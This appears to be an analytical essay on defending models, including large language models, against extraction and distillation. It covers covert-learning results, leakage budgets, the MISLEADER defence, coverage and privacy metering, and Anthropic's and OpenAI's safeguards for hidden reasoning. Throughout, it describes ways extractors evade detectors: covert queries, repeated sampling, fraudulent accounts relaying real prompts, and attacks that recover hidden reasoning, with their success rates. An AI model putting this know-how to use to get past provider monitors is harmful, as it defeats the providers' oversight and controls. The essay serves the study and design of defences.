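The main theorem rules this out for a large class of models, those that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. If the sub-exponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound while meeting a basic form of completeness. The attack works against every such defence and doesn't depend on how the defence works. The extractor can also fix all its queries in advance, so the provider can't detect it by checking whether a user adapts its queries to earlier answers.

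An efficient detector will flag covert extractors about as often as it flags honest users who send random inputs. The difference between the two rates becomes negligible as the problem grows. If the provider lowers the threshold to catch more extractors, the share of these honest users it flags will rise by about as much.

Canetti and Karchmer also consider an observer who can change the answers before the learner receives them. Under the same assumption, a learner who has some genuine random examples will, with high probability, either notice the changes and stop or still learn a good model. A provider could therefore make an extractor give up, but couldn't rely on tricking it into training a bad copy.

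Several of this theorem's conditions do not fit a commercial prediction service. The algorithm for decision trees assumes that ordinary inputs are strings of independent, evenly random bits, but real customers' data rarely are. In loan applications, age and retirement income tend to go together. Photographs look nothing like random pixels, so random queries to an image classifier would stand out immediately. Karchmer extends covert learning to some distributions in which each input varies independently with its own probabilities, but only for models that depend on very few inputs. The permitted number grows with the logarithm of the total, so it would be on the order of 10 for a model with 1,000 inputs.

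Covert learning also adds nothing when random examples are enough to learn the model. The observer could then learn it from the record as well, and the extractor could send ordinary queries. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) describes this restriction as necessary under the original definition and calls for definitions that apply more broadly.

The theorem describes what happens as problems grow, so a "polynomial" number of queries may still be far too many to buy, and a particular small model may be easy to monitor. It doesn't show that detectors are useless against today's attacks. But a detector that catches every known attack may miss the next one, and no proof of security will cover all decision trees of polynomial size unless the LPN assumption fails.

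### Detecting intent and metering leakage

To detect an extractor, the provider has to decide whether a user intends to copy the model, and the user's queries may contain no evidence of that. A leakage budget instead limits how much every user can learn about the model, so an extractor uses it up even by sending ordinary queries. The provider doesn't need to know why a user is asking.

A limit on how much each user learns will also stop an honest customer who learns as much as an extractor. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor checks whether a model treats different groups fairly. The auditor begins with 1,000 possible models, or about 10 bits of uncertainty. The audit removes about 5.64 bits and leaves 20 candidates, so the auditor has ruled out 98% of the possibilities while trying only to measure bias. The same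 paper proves that finding a small set of these fairness queries that identifies the model exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they are a poor tool for deliberate extraction. A meter that counts bits would still count everything they reveal against the auditor's limit.

A budget also works only if the provider's estimate rises as the user learns, and covert learning prevents this when the estimate comes from a surrogate. To the provider, the extractor's queries and answers look like random examples, from which the model is hard to learn. An efficiently trained surrogate would therefore remain poor even as the extractor used its knowledge of how it designed the queries to build a good copy.

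To be safe against such an extractor, the provider would have to limit the most that anyone could learn from a given number of answers, which brings back the query cap. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models openly while their owners keep control, includes a formula for a cap of this kind. To prevent extraction to within an error of ε, the number of authorised answers N has to satisfy

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

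Here d measures the model's complexity, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and c is a constant. With d = 50, δ = 0.05 and c set to 1 for illustration, the cap is about 5,300 answers for ε = 0.1 and 530,000 for ε = 0.01. A simpler model needs a lower cap, because fewer answers are enough to learn it.

This bound assumes randomly drawn queries. For the halfspace with 50 features, an extractor who designs its queries needs only about 460, so a cap meant to stop every extractor would have to be lower than that. Many honest customers would reach it within days. Detection can still help, because a provider that reliably blocks designed queries can set a higher cap for everyone else. The provider then has to account for honest customers who send unusual queries too.

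### A defence that treats every query alike

*MISLEADER* changes the model instead of judging users' intent. Attackers can often obtain images similar to a model's training data, so Cheng and colleagues replace the provider's model with three smaller networks of different designs and return the average of their confidence values. Every user gets answers from the same three networks, and the provider stores no history.

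During training, each network plays against a simulated extractor:

1. The simulated extractor learns to imitate the network's answers to altered training images, which the researchers crop, flip, distort, recolour or turn grey.
2. The network then adjusts itself to agree with the original model on ordinary images while making the simulated extractor's imitation worse.

A weight λ sets how much of the first aim is sacrificed for the second. The researchers combine different designs because a copy is usually more accurate when its design matches that of the network it imitates.

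They tested the defence against two attacks that invent their own images and one, Knockoff Nets, that uses real ones. The table gives the accuracy of the copies, using the same type of copy before and after within each attack:

| Attack | MNIST, without → with MISLEADER | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented images, confidence values | 98.8% → 11.8% | 87.4% → 40.7% | 58.7% → 15.3% |
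| Invented images, labels only | Not reported | 84.7% → 71.0% | 72.6% → 55.8% |
| Real images (Knockoff Nets) | 90.2% → 40.4% | 85.4% → 54.9% | 53.0% → 28.8% |

Honest users lost no measured accuracy. The protected service matched the original model's 98.9% accuracy on MNIST. It was slightly more accurate than the original on CIFAR-10 (95.5% against 94.9%) and CIFAR-100 (78.2% against 76.7%), which Cheng and colleagues attribute to combining several networks.

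Some customers could still get less accurate predictions than the averages suggest. A customer may send badly cropped or black-and-white photographs, which resemble the images on which the networks were trained to be hard to imitate, but the researchers measured accuracy only on clean test images. They also didn't report whether the confidence values remained reliable, which matters to a customer who sends uncertain cases to a human. The provider also has to train three networks against simulated extractors and run all three for every query. Cheng and colleagues list the training overhead as something to improve.

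The defence is weakest against extractors that send ordinary images, which is the case that most motivates it. Two of the three attacks send invented images, which are unusual queries. The labels-only attack lost just 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10, because the service has to keep its top labels correct to remain useful. An extractor with ordinary CIFAR-10 images would receive the right label about 95% of the time, and MixMatch needs only those labels from the provider. Cheng and colleagues didn't test MixMatch, and leave attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

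## Do these measures carry over to large language models?

Researchers developed surrogates, coverage measures and privacy accounting mainly for models that return a label, some confidence values or a fixed-length list of numbers. A large language model returns text, one token at a time, and a single answer can contain thousands of tokens. It also does many unrelated jobs, so an extractor may want only one of its skills. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek extracted abilities including legal work, creative writing and agentic functions (carrying out tasks in several steps), and Moonshot extracted abilities including software engineering and maths.

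### A surrogate for every customer

A provider could measure what one customer has learned by further training a small language model on that customer's prompts and the answers they received, then testing it. This takes a lot of computation, but not an impossible amount. Training needs roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens, training an 8-billion-parameter model on one pass through an account's history would take about 80 seconds on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Repeating this every day for a million such accounts would keep more than 900 processors busy, not counting the testing.

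The result might be too imprecise to use. If a surrogate gets half of 500 test problems right, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the provider couldn't reliably detect a gain of less than about 4 points. The small model in Khilar's simulation gained 8.8 points from all the answers a campaign collected in its first week. One account's share of those answers would probably produce a gain too small to detect.

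The provider also has to guess what the extractor does with the answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study that shows how much this matters. OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained "student" model. One version learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and records of tool use that users normally see. The other also learned from the teacher model's exact reasoning steps, which OpenAI hides from users. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the training material covered programming and defensive cybersecurity.

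The student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training, in which it imitated the teacher. Both students then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. After that, the student with the exact reasoning did better only when it could use the most computation tested for its answers, and the other student did better with less.

The value of the same text therefore depended on the student's later training and on how much computation it used, neither of which a provider can observe. A provider using a surrogate that only imitated the answers would have overestimated how much the hidden reasoning helped an extractor who continued training and answered questions with little computation.

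A surrogate trained to reproduce Claude's text also wouldn't measure what some extractors gain. Anthropic reported in February that they wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning, and a model that practises on those tasks learns from its own attempts.

### Dividing up the space of prompts

A provider can turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, as Liu and colleagues do, and count how many buckets a customer's prompts fill. But there is no agreed way to define the buckets. A request to summarise a contract and a request to find its errors contain almost the same text but require different skills. The count depends on whether the network that produces the numbers gives the two requests clearly different ones.

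Extraction campaigns that target a single skill are a bigger problem. Suppose all programming prompts fall into 5% of B4B's 4,096 buckets. An extractor could send a million of them without exceeding 5% coverage, and B4B adds almost no noise at that level. Someone who asks a chatbot about recipes, homework and holiday plans might cover more buckets. B4B treats narrow use as ordinary, but a language model's programming skill alone may be worth stealing. A provider could divide programming into many more buckets and give it a separate budget, but an honest software company would use up that budget too.

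Coverage measures also ignore repeated queries, which is reasonable for a classifier that always gives the same answer. But language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model solves a hard programming problem 20% of the time, an extractor who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one correct solution, and can run the code to find out which solutions work.

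Existing tests of distillation defences leave out this kind of attack. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), they assume that the attacker submits each prompt exactly once and trains on whatever response it gets. The paper proposes that researchers specify an attacker's query budget, data budget and interface before claiming that a defence works.

Extractors can also send prompts written by real customers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* summarises a September 2026 report in which Anthropic claims that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. The requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about 56 per account. They would score close to normal on a coverage measure calibrated on ordinary demand.

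Coverage may work better for a model with one task, because a single task presumably gives the provider a smaller and more uniform space to divide than a general assistant does. Liu and colleagues mention CAP, a 2026 defence by Kulkarni and colleagues that alters a model's outputs according to coverage. CAP protects prompt-tuned models, which developers adapt to a task by training a short block of numbers to place before each input.

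Even with a good coverage measure, the provider would need a useful way to respond. It can add a little noise to numerical outputs, but text has no direct equivalent. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine versions of three kinds of defence on three benchmarks: rewording or otherwise disturbing the answers, inserting deliberate errors, and withholding information. Most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker. Rewording answers without changing their meaning was ineffective, and the effect of withholding information depended on the task.

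### Pricing text by privacy loss

Privacy accounting based on teacher votes fits language models worst. With 250 teachers, the provider would have to train 250 language models and run all of them for every answer. The teachers would vote on each token, choosing from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, compared with ten labels for a digit classifier. They could also split over wording. If half of them start an answer with "The total is 12" and half with "12", the vote is close even though their answers mean the same thing.

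Privacy losses also add up across tokens. With the noise setting that Dziedzic and colleagues used for MNIST, one vote has a privacy loss of at most 0.69 units, so a 500-token answer with one vote per token could have a loss of up to 345. Customers who ask for long answers would use up their budgets quickly regardless of what they learned, because the meter would partly be counting tokens.

Entropy is easier to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. But unpredictable text isn't necessarily useful for training a copy. A password of 20 random lowercase letters has about 94 bits of entropy, while a 500-token proof has only 50 if the model's uncertainty averages 0.1 bits per token. A weaker model would learn nothing from the password but may learn a great deal from the proof, because only the stronger model can easily predict its steps.

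A provider could measure how surprising an answer is to a weaker model and subtract the stronger model's uncertainty. The random letters would then score close to zero, since they are equally unpredictable to both models. If each token of the proof carried 1 bit of surprise for the weaker model, the proof would score 450 bits. The score would still include differences in style and depend on the provider's guess about which model the extractor is training.

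Privacy loss has limits as a measure even when the secret is the training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) considers attackers who try to recover passages of that data word for word through a language model's interface. It proves that a tight differential-privacy budget doesn't necessarily make this unlikely. The paper instead sets an upper bound on the expected number of attempts needed to reproduce a passage, which a provider can relate to queries, tokens, money or time. Those units would suit a budget, but the bound applies to a particular passage, and an extractor copying a skill has no single passage to reproduce.

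### Counting bits per query

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) comes closer to metering information directly. It relates the minimum number of queries an attack needs, N, to the amount of information each answer provides:

N = log(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the attacker's permitted error rate, and I is the mutual information between what the attacker sees and the secret it wants. If each answer provides twice as much information, the attacker needs half as many queries.

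The researchers tested this on seven language models with three kinds of attack: revealing a model's hidden instructions, making it break its rules, and recovering material that developers had tried to make it forget. The number of queries an attack needed closely followed the predicted pattern. Showing the model's reasoning, or the raw scores behind its choice of tokens, added about 0.5 bits of information per query. This reduced the median number of queries needed to make a model break its rules from thousands to tens.

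By the formula, leaking an extra half a bit per answer cuts the number of queries needed tenfold if each answer originally leaked about 0.06 bits, and a hundredfold if it leaked about 0.005 bits. A query cap that was strict enough when the model's reasoning was hidden could therefore be 10 to 100 times too high once the reasoning is visible.

These numbers don't directly measure model extraction. Each of the three attacks has a definite goal, such as recovering a particular set of instructions, but the ability to write good software isn't a fixed secret of known length. The formula also gives the minimum number of queries an attack could need, so a customer who sent that many may have learned much less.

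### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic has concentrated on its model's reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes the company calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic claims that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

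| Defence | What it does | Possible cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of reasoning data | Restricts where a customer can reuse Claude's encrypted reasoning | Developers may have to change their software |
| Two-stage classifier | Blocks requests that try to extract reasoning | The classifier may block a legitimate request |
| Usage caps and bans | Limit or remove persistent abusers | A mistaken ban ends the service |
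| Charges for blocked requests | Make repeated attempts more expensive | A customer may pay without getting an answer |

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains the separation in more detail. The programming interface returns Claude's reasoning encrypted, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Affected customers now have to return it with the earlier conversation unchanged, or the service reports an error. They can drop the old reasoning, but Claude then works without it and may use many more tokens. On several recent models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

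Anthropic first applied the rule against changing the conversation to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because abuse was most concentrated in new accounts. For two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule covers all API accounts. Software that shortens long conversations by rewriting earlier messages will probably need changes.

Anthropic restricts encrypted reasoning to one account, which, like B4B's transformations, makes it harder for coordinated accounts to combine what they receive. The restriction covers only the reasoning, so an operator can still pool ordinary answers from thousands of accounts.

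The claimed reduction also concerns reasoning tokens. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number extracted is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. If distillers had previously extracted a billion reasoning tokens, they would now get between 10 million and 100 million.

These are the company's own figures, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that they aren't an independent audit. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so its count would also fall if some distillers switched to methods it misses and kept getting the data. According to KultureGeek, the company acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses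 copieurs* adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

### The missing denominator

Anthropic also claims a false positive rate below 0.1%, but neither Reuters nor KultureGeek says whether that is a share of honest requests or of honest accounts. If it is a share of requests, an honest customer who sends 100,000 a month could have nearly 100 of them blocked, whereas most such customers would probably never have one blocked if it is a share of accounts.

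The error rate is more likely to be a share of requests, though this is an inference. KultureGeek attributes the rate to the filters that examine requests, and reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests where those filters have an error rate below 0.1%. The rate wouldn't cover bans based on other evidence, such as payment methods shared by several accounts.

Anthropic has been more specific about another safeguard. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's estimate for a measure in Claude Fable 5 that quietly makes the model less effective at some work. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, those affected would have at least 30% of their requests degraded. The share of all traffic alone would have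 hidden this. (Neither figure is a false positive rate, since some of the affected organisations may be the intended targets.)

### OpenAI's campaign against extraction

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts to obtain its models' protected reasoning. The attempts began in early July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests fitting the extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had fully disrupted this group by 28 July.

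The busiest two days thus averaged no more than four requests per user. A meter that treated these requests like any others would have recorded almost nothing for each account. OpenAI found the campaign through patterns in the campaign's prompts and attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot.

OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and strengthened its controls on new accounts. It also separated hidden reasoning more strictly between users, organisations and model families. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI added checks to keep text that might expose reasoning from reaching the user.

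The report doesn't make clear how much information leaked. The 16,000 requests are a count of attempts, which OpenAI said were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI didn't disclose a success rate, the models targeted or how many users had links to Moonshot.

In November, OpenAI published success rates from internal tests, though not from the July campaign. Automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request or from the current one:

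| Reasoning the attacks tried to recover | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker trying to extract the reasoning from an earlier request would need about 500 attempts per success, up from about two. The defence in effect raises the price of each success, especially if the provider charges for failed attempts, as Anthropic does. But these rates are averages, and a real attacker would keep using whichever attack worked best.

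OpenAI's safeguards outside the models still focus on accounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week and shares signs of extraction with other providers.

### How close companies come to metering information

Anthropic's count of extracted reasoning tokens resembles a leakage estimate in one way, in that it gives more weight to the text a copier values most. The total number of tokens sold would be a poor substitute because, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, much distillation uses many tokens to process existing data and yields only a few good tokens to train on. The article describes the impact of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February as "very mixed".

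To turn the count into a leakage budget, Anthropic would have to keep a running total for each customer or linked group and tighten limits as that total grew. As of late 2026, neither company appears to have published a cumulative leakage estimate. The usage caps Anthropic describes apply to persistent abusers, so they depend on a judgement about the user's behaviour.

Counting only extracted reasoning would be unusually fair to honest heavy users. A software company can send millions of programming requests without trying to recover hidden reasoning, so its total would stay near zero. A budget based on coverage or privacy cost would penalise that company for the volume or variety of its requests.

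A meter that counted only hidden reasoning would miss whatever leaks through ordinary answers, however many a customer collected. One of the students in OpenAI's study learned only from what users normally see, and such a meter would have recorded no leakage to it.
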